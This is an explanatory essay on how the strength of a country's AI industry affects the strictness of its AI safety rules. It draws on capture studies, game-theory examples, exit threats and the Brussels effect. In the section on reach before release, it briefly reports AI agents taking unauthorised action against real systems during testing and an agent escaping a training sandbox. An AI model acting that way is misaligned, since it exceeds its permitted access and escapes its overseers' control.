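# How the strength of a country's AI industry affects the strictness of its AI safety rules

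## What does it mean to host AI developers, and how is the strictness of safety rules measured?

Governments began writing rules for artificial intelligence in earnest after late 2022, when chatbots and image generators reached the general public. Some of these rules concern safety in a narrow sense. They aim to stop the most capable AI models from helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and from acting in ways that people cannot correct. Companies in the United States and China build most of the models that raise these worries. Other countries have smaller developers, a foreign company's laboratory, or only customers of foreign AI companies.

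A government with leading AI companies at home has a reason to regulate them lightly, since they bring investment, tax revenue and influence abroad. It also has power over them that no other government has, because their staff, offices and legal headquarters are within its jurisdiction. A strong domestic industry could therefore be associated with either looser or stricter safety rules. Determining which is true requires a definition of hosting and a way to measure strictness.

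### General-purpose models and the frontier

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, summarising contracts and answering medical questions, and other companies can build it into their own products. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal concept to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act's definition also mentions that developers usually train such models on a large amount of data using "self-supervision", meaning that the model learns by predicting missing parts of the data, such as the next word of a text, without people labelling the answers. In the debates of 2023, most people called these "foundation models".

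Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a rough indicator of a model's capability before anyone has tested it. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations. An AI chip of the kind developers used in 2024 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need about 3,000 years to perform that many, and 100,000 chips at full speed about twelve days. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and 10^26 operations is a convenient threshold when the definition needs a number.

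Training is also the stage where a government's power over the developer matters most. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but the images may appear anywhere the model is used. A country without a frontier developer can punish the user or restrict the product, but it has much less influence over training because it must deal with companies that, in Schwab and colleagues' words, "it cannot license or tax".

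### Hosting is a matter of degree

The simplest test of whether a jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer is whether one has its headquarters there. Schwab and colleagues combine this test with the compute threshold. They count a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. They classify Britain, France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as non-hosts, but call France and Canada boundary cases.

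| Country | Main developers, late 2026 | Place on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Host country |
| China | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, Alibaba | Host country, some months behind on capability |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind (American parent) | Partial host, through a major laboratory |
| France | Mistral AI | Home of a developer below the frontier |
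| Canada | Cohere | Home of a developer below the frontier |
| South Korea | Naver, Kakao | Home of developers below the frontier |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute, G42 | Home of state-backed developers below the frontier; partial host through data centres |

China's place in the table rests more on capability than on compute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent assessments in mid-2026 put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for the main training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, which comes to well under 10^26 operations even if every chip ran at full speed. A strict compute test would have excluded DeepSeek then, though few people would have said China had no frontier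 industry.

Britain is the hardest case to classify. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and the merged unit, Google DeepMind, still has strong ties to the city. But much of the authority moved to California in 2026. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google's AI research and operations, relocated to the company's Californian headquarters. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and long-time chief executive, gave up day-to-day management to become chairman and stayed in London. In November, however, Google announced a plan to buy another building near its London offices (Alessi, 2026, *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross*). For safety rules, where decisions are made probably matters more than where Google has offices. A British regulator could inspect the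 London laboratory and question its staff, but the executives who decide when to train and release Gemini, Google's main model, are now mostly in California.

The location of a developer's headquarters can become ambiguous too. Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, signed a merger agreement with the German developer Aleph Alpha in September 2026. The merger is subject to regulatory approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*), and Cohere plans dual headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The following month, Canada's government committed up to $1.6 billion to an equity stake in Cohere, alongside private investors (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*). Evan Solomon, the country's AI minister, explained such stakes as part of a strategy to keep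 AI champions from leaving (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*). A government that worries about losing its developer in this way is in a weaker position as host than the United States is with OpenAI.

State ownership does not itself make a country a host, though it changes what the government stands to lose. A developer can have owners outside its home country, as Mistral, the main French developer, does. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 (Euronews, *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round*, 2026). Samsung, a Korean company, led the round, which valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the participants. Luxembourg and South Korea are not hosts of Mistral, since neither can regulate the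 company as its home state. The French state is both Mistral's home regulator and, through Bpifrance, one of its investors.

Data centres are the weakest form of hosting. They bring construction and electricity demand, and a government can in principle cut off a building full of chips. Prabhakar and colleagues separate public supercomputers and private training clusters from "cloud regions", groups of data centres that sell general computing services to local customers. Dozens of countries have a cloud region, but having one is almost no evidence that anybody trains advanced models there. The Emirates go well beyond this and are planning very large AI sites with American companies. South Korea plans to have more than 260,000 AI chips in public and private hands, and its firms Samsung and SK Hynix supply memory for AI systems worldwide. It therefore has a strong AI industry in a broader sense,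 but no developer at the frontier.

### The parts of stringency

The strictness of a safety rule depends on how much it demands, whom it covers, how legally binding it is and how it is enforced. These can vary independently, so it helps to assess each one separately before comparing countries.

Legal force is the easiest aspect of strictness to observe. Binding law creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce, while soft law (guidance, voluntary codes, strategies) does not. Prabhakar and colleagues rate legal force from 1 to 5. In their worked example, which covers only named AI instruments, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act, both binding statutes, score 5. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a detailed set of official recommendations, scores 2. They stress that the score describes only legal status, since the Singaporean guidance may be clearer about what a company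 should do than a broadly worded statute is.

A law may cover the company that trains a model, the business that builds it into a product, or anyone who uses AI for a sensitive purpose such as hiring. The Korean statute has two tests for coverage. Whether AI is "high-impact" depends on the sector and the consequences for people, while whether it is "high-performance" depends partly on training compute. A hospital's diagnostic tool could meet the first test while falling far short of the second. The compute test is the relevant one for a study of frontier developers, since a law can place heavy demands on hospitals and banks but very few on the companies that train the models.

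Four duties recur in laws and proposals on advanced models. A developer may have to assess severe risks, test the model for dangerous capabilities, publish a safety framework (a document that sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them), and report serious incidents to an authority. Schwab and colleagues count a testing duty only if the text identifies what the test must measure, so a rule that requires an annual audit without specifying what the auditor examines does not qualify. Their threshold for a serious incident, taken from the OECD, is death or comparable harm, which excludes near misses. Two countries with "mandatory incident reporting" could receive quite different information, depending on how their rules define an incident.

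Enforcement depends on both the powers a regulator has on paper and how it uses them. The law may allow a regulator to demand documents, order an outside audit, impose fines or halt a product. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws, lists supervisory tools and sanctions under separate headings. This separation is sensible because an authority that can impose large fines but cannot look inside a company may never learn that it has grounds to fine it. Reading statutes cannot establish whether a regulator has used its powers. Prabhakar and colleagues explicitly exclude that question and evaluate what a government's policy provides on paper.

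### Why counts and totals mislead

The quickest way to compare countries is to count their AI laws. The Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical survey, counts AI bills passed in the G20 countries. The OECD keeps a broader inventory that also includes strategies and guidance. Schwab and colleagues point out that these inventories often record an instrument's existence and status, but not which duties it imposes, on whom, or with what force. China would rank above the EU on a count simply because it spread its AI rules over several measures on platforms, content and data, while the EU put most of its rules into one Act.

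Counting the countries that regulate AI can mislead. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* names five "early movers", but only the EU and China had rules in effect. The American entry was an executive order that President Trump had revoked in January 2025, Canada's bill had stalled, and Brazil's had passed only one chamber. The British government called its 2023 policy a "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", although it contained no binding requirements.

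Scoring is better than counting, because an evaluator has to read the text. Prabhakar and colleagues score a country's whole portfolio of official documents, frozen at a stated date, under 25 criteria in five categories. Each criterion has several sub-criteria, and each of these gets a mark from 1 (a proper search found nothing) to 5 (fully specified). If the evaluator cannot find or reliably translate the documents, the item is "not scorable" rather than a 1. That matters for China, where information on enforcement is more public in some sectors than in others. The overall score is a weighted average:

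$$S=\sum_{c=1}^{5} w_c \sum_{j} w_{j|c} \sum_{k} w_{k|cj}\, s_{cjk}$$

Here $s_{cjk}$ is the mark for sub-criterion $k$ of criterion $j$ in category $c$, and the weights $w$ sum to one at each level. By default, all categories have equal weight, as do all criteria within a category and all sub-criteria within a criterion.

Under these defaults, legal force (sub-criterion 8.4) has little effect on the total score. It is one of at least four sub-criteria under "enforceability", which is one of six criteria in its category, so its weight is at most 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4, or 1/120. If Singapore turned its guidance into a statute as binding as South Korea's and changed nothing else, its mark for legal force would rise from 2 to 5, but its overall score would rise by no more than 0.025 on a five-point scale. In practice a few related marks, such as the one for sanctions, would rise too, but the total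 would still barely distinguish a binding regime from a voluntary one. The paper advises readers to start from the separate categories. It does not yet apply the scheme to any country's full portfolio.

The scheme leaves out state and provincial law unless the evaluator declares otherwise, which is awkward for the United States in particular. The country has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and California's Senate Bill 53, which imposes duties on frontier developers concerning catastrophic risk and safety incidents, is a state law. A national score would exclude it, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California.

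### Legal form and practical force

Japan is the usual example of a country whose rules may have more effect than their form suggests. Its AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, allows the government to request information from companies, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance publicly. The Act imposes no fines or criminal penalties on companies, but a company that sells to ministries and banks may fear public naming more than a modest fine. Japanese ministries also have a long tradition of "administrative guidance", requests without legal force that firms tend to follow because they depend on the same officials for permits and goodwill. Prabhakar and colleagues concede that their method "can underrate soft law that strongly shapes conduct". It is not yet clear whether the 2025 Act works this way for AI developers, because it is little more than a year old and the argument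 for its practical force is based mostly on how other Japanese industries have behaved.

Soft law can also gain force from a related binding law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but it is meant to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A company that declines to sign must still meet the Act's requirements and find its own way to prove that it does. Guidelines can gain force in a similar way when a ministry buys only from suppliers that follow them.

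A rule can also be strict in legal form but have no practical force until it starts to apply. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages, and a 2026 regulation revised the dates for several obligations on high-risk systems.

### Safety rules and their neighbours

Many laws that bind AI developers have little to do with severe risks. Privacy law limits what personal data a company may collect, copyright law covers the books and images in training data, and export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips. These rules can be costly, and a company may complain about all of them as "AI regulation", but a government can make any of them strict without requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities. Some statutes contain both kinds of rule. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models include a copyright duty as well as extra duties for models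 that pose systemic risk, so anyone measuring the strictness of safety rules has to separate the two kinds clause by clause.

How strict China's AI rules appear depends on what is measured. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, developers must register their models, carry out security assessments and follow content and national-security guidelines before they offer a service to the public. Since September 2025, they have also had to label specified kinds of synthetic content. These rules control what reaches the public more strictly than any federal rule in the United States. But the 2023 measures do not require developers to publish a safety framework, and they do not cover models that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, because they apply only to services for the public.

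## Why might hosting AI developers loosen a country's safety rules?

Suppose a safety rule would prevent $6 billion of harm a year inside a country and cost AI developers $10 billion a year. If the country has no AI developers, most of that cost falls on foreign shareholders, staff and tax authorities. Perhaps $2 billion of it reaches the country itself, because its businesses pay more for AI models and get new ones later. Its government adopts the rule because the harm prevented exceeds the country's share of the cost. A country that hosts the developers would bear the full $10 billion, so its government rejects the same rule.

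Nobody in this example has made a mistake or taken a bribe. Both governments want the best result for their own country, and they differ only in how much of the cost lands there. If $B$ is the harm that the rule prevents at home, $C$ is its cost to developers and $s$ is the share of that cost that stays in the country, a government of this kind adopts the rule when

$$B > sC$$

With these numbers the decision flips at $s = 0.6$. A partial host that bears half the cost would still adopt the rule.

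Real governments have to guess at all three quantities, and much of what they know comes from the developers. Governments may also fear that a rival country won't adopt the rule, or that the developers will leave. All of this can make a host more lenient than the simple sum suggests.

### National champions

A national champion is a domestic company that a government favours because it expects the company's success to bring strategic or economic benefits. A profitable AI developer pays wages and taxes, and local pension funds may own its shares, so a rule that costs the developer money costs the country money too.

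Governments expect more than this from AI. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* describes what American allies could gain by attracting parts of the leading developers. A country that could switch off a tenth of the world's capacity for running AI models could push up prices everywhere, much as oil exporters can. The country could also hold a developer to a contract, because the developer would have assets there to lose. And if AI replaces many workers, income tax will shrink while the profits of AI companies grow, so a country that taxes those profits will be better able to pay for the disruption. A government that believes this may count the loss to the nation as larger than the loss to the company, which makes $s$ greater than 1.

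Companies have encouraged governments to think this way for years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, which called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Economic theory gives governments a reason to favour a domestic AI developer. In the 1980s the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that in an industry with only a few firms and unusually high profits, a government can make its country richer by helping the domestic firm take business from a foreign one. Frontier AI may be such an industry, since the enormous fixed costs of training a model mean that few companies can do it. Sparing a developer an expensive safety rule would then work like a subsidy that doesn't appear in the budget.

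The subsidy has value only if the rule would have held the company back. Abiri cites the Porter hypothesis, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde's 1995 argument that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that offset some or all of the cost of complying. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI safety. A factory that cuts its emissions may save fuel, but testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons doesn't make the model cheaper. Abiri also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

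The better objection seems to come from Anu Bradford, a legal scholar whose work Abiri also uses. She attributes Europe's weakness in technology mostly to shallow and fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If she is right, a government that drops a safety rule to help a favoured domestic company gives up protection for little benefit. However, her evidence concerns privacy and competition law, and a requirement to test a model could delay its release in a way that a privacy rule does not.

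If governments loosen safety rules to protect their national AI champions, they should be more lenient when more of the cost of regulation falls at home. They should therefore regulate their own developers lightly and be quite willing to regulate foreign ones. A company's ownership should also affect how lenient they are. For example, because Samsung owns a stake in Mistral, part of any future loss to Mistral would fall outside France.

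### Regulatory capture

Champion logic assumes that the government is pursuing the national interest, even if it has the economics wrong. Regulatory capture means that a regulated industry steers rules or regulators towards its own interest and away from the public's. In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that industries generally obtain their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that a favourable rule may be worth a great deal of money to each of a handful of firms, which will pay lobbyists to get it, but costs each citizen so little that few ever learn about it, let alone base their vote on it.

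*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes three features that make AI especially prone to regulatory capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise that they lack expertise ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies.

In the example, capture distorts the government's estimates. Suppose a cheaper rule prevents harm worth 6 and costs developers 4. A host country should adopt it, because it gains 2 overall. But if officials learn about the risks mainly from developers, they may put the harm at 3 and reject the rule. Capture would therefore lead hosts to reject even some rules that would benefit them overall. It should be worse in host countries, because that is where developers have their staff, make political donations and offer former officials well-paid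 jobs.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early study of how this might happen in AI policy, is based on interviews with 17 policy experts about the industry's influence in the United States.

| Channel | What it involves | Experts who named it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions get attention | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct appeals | 13 |
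| Academic capture | Influencing research, for instance through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials and the public learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to people with prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that gave too much weight to some goals. The counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works.

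Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 articles, 25 collected by hand and 75 sampled from Reuters. The Reuters articles came from three periods around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team found 249 instances, 79 in the hand-collected articles and 170 in the Reuters ones.

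The total is less informative than it looks because the results depend heavily on which articles a researcher picks. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles. The "revolving door", in which people move between government and industry jobs, appeared in 24% and 5%. Journalists report what is visible and new, so a lawsuit is more likely to make the news than a quiet meeting with a regulator. The coders also often disagreed. Two people independently labelled each of the 100 articles. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

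Many of the instances also raise a problem of definition, because they involved companies disregarding or stretching existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws. That may be serious misconduct, but a company can break a law without having captured the people who wrote it. Birhane and colleagues say their results cannot show whether any mechanism changed a regulatory outcome. They also did not compare host countries with others, and they note that the EU's technology laws are the largest target of corporate lobbying although most of the companies concerned are American. The study does establish the range of tactics and the arguments that go with them. The most common argument, found in 16 articles, was that "regulation stifles innovation". Governments repeated the industry's framing most often in articles that also appealed to competitiveness. This makes capture and champion logic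 hard to separate in practice, since an official who repeats a company's argument may be under its influence or may simply agree with it.

#### Who speaks to Congress

Congressional hearings are a better place to look for industry influence because there is a record of who testified. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that industry's share of witnesses at AI-related hearings rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the one that began in 2025. The report calls industry the largest group, although a mixed category that includes civil society and nonprofit organisations made up 38%. The share of academics fell from 26% to 15%, and that of government witnesses from 35% to 10%. The change matters more because the number of witnesses also grew, from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. But Stanford HAI offers an innocent explanation, which is that companies now build most frontier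 models and so have more of the relevant knowledge.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. She identified three ideas that senators took up from industry witnesses: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. When discussing the benefits, senators sometimes dropped the companies' own caveats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that its systems could not yet help to cure cancer, while Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

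Leach's claim that industry dominated the hearings is less well supported. She writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels just eight of them solely as technology industry. Several others were academics with industry ties or former employees, including critics of the companies. It is also hard to tell from a transcript who persuaded whom, since a senator who says that AI cannot be stopped may have believed it before the hearing.

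*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found less sign of industry dominance in a different part of American policymaking, the written comments that anybody can send when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. It analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 such requests about AI and found that companies were not swamping regulators with technical material. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. The finding covers only one formal channel, and a company whose executives can meet the agency's head has less need to submit evidence in writing.

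#### Can capture make rules stricter?

A law that suits an industry does not prove that the industry captured the lawmakers. Tran and colleagues take this point from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, and it applies to nearly all the evidence above. A government might decide on the merits that it is too early for strict rules, and from outside that decision would look the same as one made under the industry's influence.

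Capture also does not always weaken rules. The industries Stigler described often wanted regulation, because licences and entry requirements kept out competitors. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, warns that AI safety rules could serve the same purpose, and its paper *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that large AI companies often help to write the rules that bind them. At the first of the hearings Leach studied, Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Such licensing could keep out start-ups, which, unlike large developers, cannot afford a licensing department.

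*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) casts doubt on this, since technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers of this kind in recent decades. It points instead to other groups, such as lawyers, universities, health care providers and media companies, that might try to sway an AI regulator because AI threatens their income. If they succeeded, the rules could well become stricter for reasons that have little to do with safety.

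So capture by developers doesn't necessarily produce lenient rules, only rules that developers can accept. A law that looks demanding but requires only what the leading companies already do would fit the theory well. If a law forced those companies to do something new and expensive, that would be evidence against capture, at least by them.

### Rivalry between states

A host may want a rule and still refuse it because another host won't adopt it. The cheaper rule from the capture example shows why. It prevents harm worth 6 and costs 4, so a country gains 2 if its rival adopts the rule too. Now suppose that a country which adopts the rule alone also loses 5 to the rival, in sales or strategic advantage. The invented payoffs, with country A's first, are:

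| | B adopts the rule | B does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A adopts the rule** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **A does not** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off without the rule, and the same is true for B. So both go without it and get 0 each, although both would prefer 2 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise without lobbying and even when both countries understand the risks. A country with no developer has no 5 to lose, so it doesn't face this dilemma.

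Abiri, a law professor in China, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments believe that national security depends on leading in AI, that rules slow developers down, and that their rival will not wait. They then postpone or weaken safety rules until they have secured a lead, which gives the rival another reason to do the same. Senator Ted Cruz made the American version of this argument when he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

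The policy makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules cause enough delay to matter, and getting ahead adds more security than the lack of rules removes. Abiri disputes all three conditions. First, he notes that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one in a public chatbot ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI. Second, he cites British regulatory "sandboxes", where financial firms that tested products under supervision reached the market faster and raised more money. Third, he argues that dangerous capabilities spread to adversaries along with everything else, so a country that races ahead without safeguards faces the same threats with fewer defences.

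His first two arguments are in tension. If a lead lasted ten years, a government could easily spend six months of it on safety tests. But the leading Chinese systems are only months behind, so a six-month delay could erase most or all of the United States' advantage. Abiri himself mentions a delay of this length, when a mandatory security assessment held back Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, for roughly six months. He also reports that Chinese reviews later took only weeks once companies knew what paperwork to submit, so the length of the delay depends a great deal on how a government runs the process. He relies mostly on his third argument, that a lead of a few months is not worth what a country gives up to keep it. That is a judgement about risk, and people who believe AI could soon decide wars will not share it.

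It is harder to establish how much rivalry drives policy. Politicians who already dislike regulation have good reason to cite China. China also imposes binding rules on its own developers, which counts against the idea that rivals must drop all restraints. Abiri argues that Beijing eased its 2023 rules on generative AI partly to compete in the AI race, while keeping its controls on content. He acknowledges that he infers this motive from public statements, because the deliberations are secret.

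States also compete for business. *AI regulation* (2025), by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes regulation as a game in several moves. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, the government decides whether to pursue the evaders, and companies may finally withdraw from the market. When several countries are involved, a company can practise regulatory arbitrage by moving activities to wherever the rules suit it best. On this account, President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which cancelled earlier safety measures, was partly an invitation to companies to move to the United States, and it made strict rules riskier for other countries. Lancieri and colleagues argue that countries face a dilemma, because allowing arbitrage weakens their rules, while insisting on their own rules breaks up the market and raises costs. They expect a fragmented world,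 with some cooperation among allies.

When countries compete for AI business, a government that wants to attract a developer has as much reason to offer lenient rules as one that already hosts a developer, and perhaps more. Leicht's proposals for attracting American companies include tax breaks and exemptions from copyright and data protection law, although he does not suggest dropping safety tests. If many governments made such offers, rules would loosen in countries with and without developers, and the difference between the two groups might be small.

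Whether a developer can avoid a rule by moving also depends on what the rule covers. A developer can avoid a rule on training in a country by training its models elsewhere, but it can only avoid a rule on everything sold there by giup its customers in that country. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever the developer is based, so a developer that moved from Paris to San Francisco would still have to comply if it kept selling in Europe.

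Hosting AI developers may weaken a country's enforcement of its safety rules more than the text of those rules. Several large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, which makes Ireland's data protection authority their main supervisor under the EU's privacy law. Ireland had the same law as every other member state, but its neighbours thought it was too lenient with the companies it hosted. Lancieri and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that the companies captured the authority and so prevented enforcement, since it fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. However, it did so only after a board of European regulators had instructed it to impose a fine.

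### Threats to leave

An exit threat is a company's warning that it will leave a country, or withhold its products there, if the rules become too strict. It can work even when officials mostly disbelieve it. The rule that prevents harm worth 6 and costs 4 gives the country a net gain of 2. Suppose the developer's presence is worth 40 to the country (again an invented number). If officials think the rule raises the chance of departure by more than 5 percentage points, the expected loss exceeds 2 and they should drop the rule. This threshold falls as the developer's value to the country rises.

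The best-known threat to leave over AI rules came from OpenAI, which is based in the US, not the EU. In May 2023 Sam Altman said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still being negotiated. Within days he wrote that it had no plans to leave. Leaving would have meant giving up a very large market, while Europe would have lost access to ChatGPT and some local business. Companies more often withhold a product for a while, which is a smaller sacrifice than leaving. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple delayed AI products in Europe and cited legal uncertainty.

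A country that hosts a developer faces the more serious threat that the developer will move. Anthropic came close to such a warning in March 2025, when it told the American government that developers might have to relocate overseas if they could not get enough electricity. But its complaint was about power supply rather than safety rules, and it asked the government to remove obstacles to building.

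Two arguments from 2026 suggest that an American frontier developer could hardly carry out a threat to leave. Both followed a dispute in which the Pentagon moved to bar Anthropic from defence contracts, and some Europeans began to wonder whether the company might move to Europe. Leicht argues that it could not take its computing power with it. Anthropic had around a million specialised chips coming into use at a single Amazon project, while all of Europe's public supercomputers together had roughly 57,000 AI chips. A developer also needs to raise enormous sums, and American capital markets are by far the best place to do so. A company that spent two years rebuilding all this abroad would fall behind its competitors.

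Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026) adds that the president could forbid the move. Advanced chips fall under American export controls, and shipping them abroad counts as an export even if the company still owns them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president block transactions with foreign parties in response to an unusual threat from abroad, which could stop a company from transferring its money and trained models. The president can use both powers without a vote in Congress. A company couldn't move its chips secretly either, because smugglers move a few thousand at a time and a frontier developer would have to move millions. Redwood Research concludes that threatening to relocate gives companies no leverage.

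That conclusion probably holds for a complete departure, provided that the president wants to prevent it. But a developer can put its next data centre or research team abroad without breaking any law. In 2025, OpenAI told the British government that investment and talent would flow to countries whose rules encourage the training of models. Leicht thinks gradual expansion into allied countries is realistic, while Redwood Research expects even that to provoke the American government if it goes far enough. Export controls also don't stop a company from moving from California to Texas. Such a move would free it only from duties that depend on where it is based, but a governor may still worry about losing the jobs.

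Countries with smaller AI industries have more reason to fear that developers will leave. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British network for technology companies, 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters out of the country. Saying so doesn't commit them to moving, and most of them do not train AI models. But a company with a few hundred staff and rented computing power can move in a way that OpenAI cannot. Canada committed to buying a stake in Cohere partly in response to this risk. If threats to leave loosen safety rules anywhere, they should do so in countries like Canada and France, where the developers are small enough to move and the government has no obvious replacement for them.

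## Why might hosting AI developers tighten the rules?

AI safety rules probably work better in a country with developers than in one without, although the example of the $6 billion rule assumed they work equally well in both. A host country can send inspectors into a laboratory while a model is still in training and forbid its release if the tests go badly. Other countries can act only when the model arrives as a product, and by then some of the harm may already have happened.

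Suppose the host can apply the rule at the source, where it prevents $12 billion of harm a year instead of $6 billion and still costs developers $10 billion. The host gains $2 billion a year, so it adopts the rule. The country without developers can apply only the weaker version, which prevents $6 billion of harm a year and costs the country $2 billion. It would adopt that version too, unless developers responded by withholding their models. If doing without the models costs the country another $5 billion a year, the rule leaves it $1 billion worse off, and it rejects the rule. The host now has the stricter law, which reverses the earlier result.

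### Reach before release

Some dangers appear before a model is on sale, so a rule that applies only to products would not cover them. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems during testing. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated computing environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

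A host country can also act quickly. In June 2026 the American commerce secretary placed Anthropic's two newest models under export controls by letter (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and the company switched them off for all customers. Foreign governments had no comparable power over those models. Schwab and colleagues found that almost no rule in the twenty jurisdictions they studied applies to a model before its developer releases it, apart from EU law and South Korea's AI statute.

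In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht concludes that middle powers, countries with weight in AI policy but no frontier developer, should stop trying to steer how the United States and China build their models, mainly because they could not enforce a rule that seriously burdened developers. If the EU's AI Act did so, an American developer could ask the US government for help, and European governments have to fear retaliation. He also thinks that regulating foreign companies through the consumer market works best when few people are paying attention. European privacy law succeeded partly because it looked like a technical matter, and AI no longer does. Leicht concedes that countries with key positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but he thinks using it would be economic suicide.

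He would rather these governments invest in defences against AI misuse. If they take his advice, a country that is worried about AI but hosts no AI developers will spend more on security instead of passing a stricter AI law, so it will look unconcerned in a comparison of statutes.

### The Brussels effect

The usual reply to Leicht is that a large market also gives a government leverage. Under what Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect", companies that must follow EU rules in Europe often find it easier to follow them everywhere, and other governments copy the rules. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected both to happen for parts of the AI Act. Their reasoning about companies depends on the cost of keeping two versions of a product. If a rule forces a change early in development, selling a different version outside Europe would mean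 maintaining two separate systems, so a company may prefer to sell the European version worldwide. The European market must also be too valuable to abandon, and customers must keep buying the product even if compliance makes it more expensive or less useful.

Researchers disagree about whether this holds for AI. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph (2026), who argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Privacy law, by contrast, made companies rebuild their data systems, and after that they had no reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. Schwab and colleagues contrast Christoph's argument with that of Iradukunda (2025), who holds that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice will follow its safety measures worldwide because the measures apply to the model itself. But Christoph makes an exception for frontier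 models, where a rule may eventually require changes to the model. Both positions therefore suggest that developers would limit extra documentation to Europe but apply changes to a model everywhere. Rules on severe risks would then be more likely to spread, though an American government would also be most likely to resist them.

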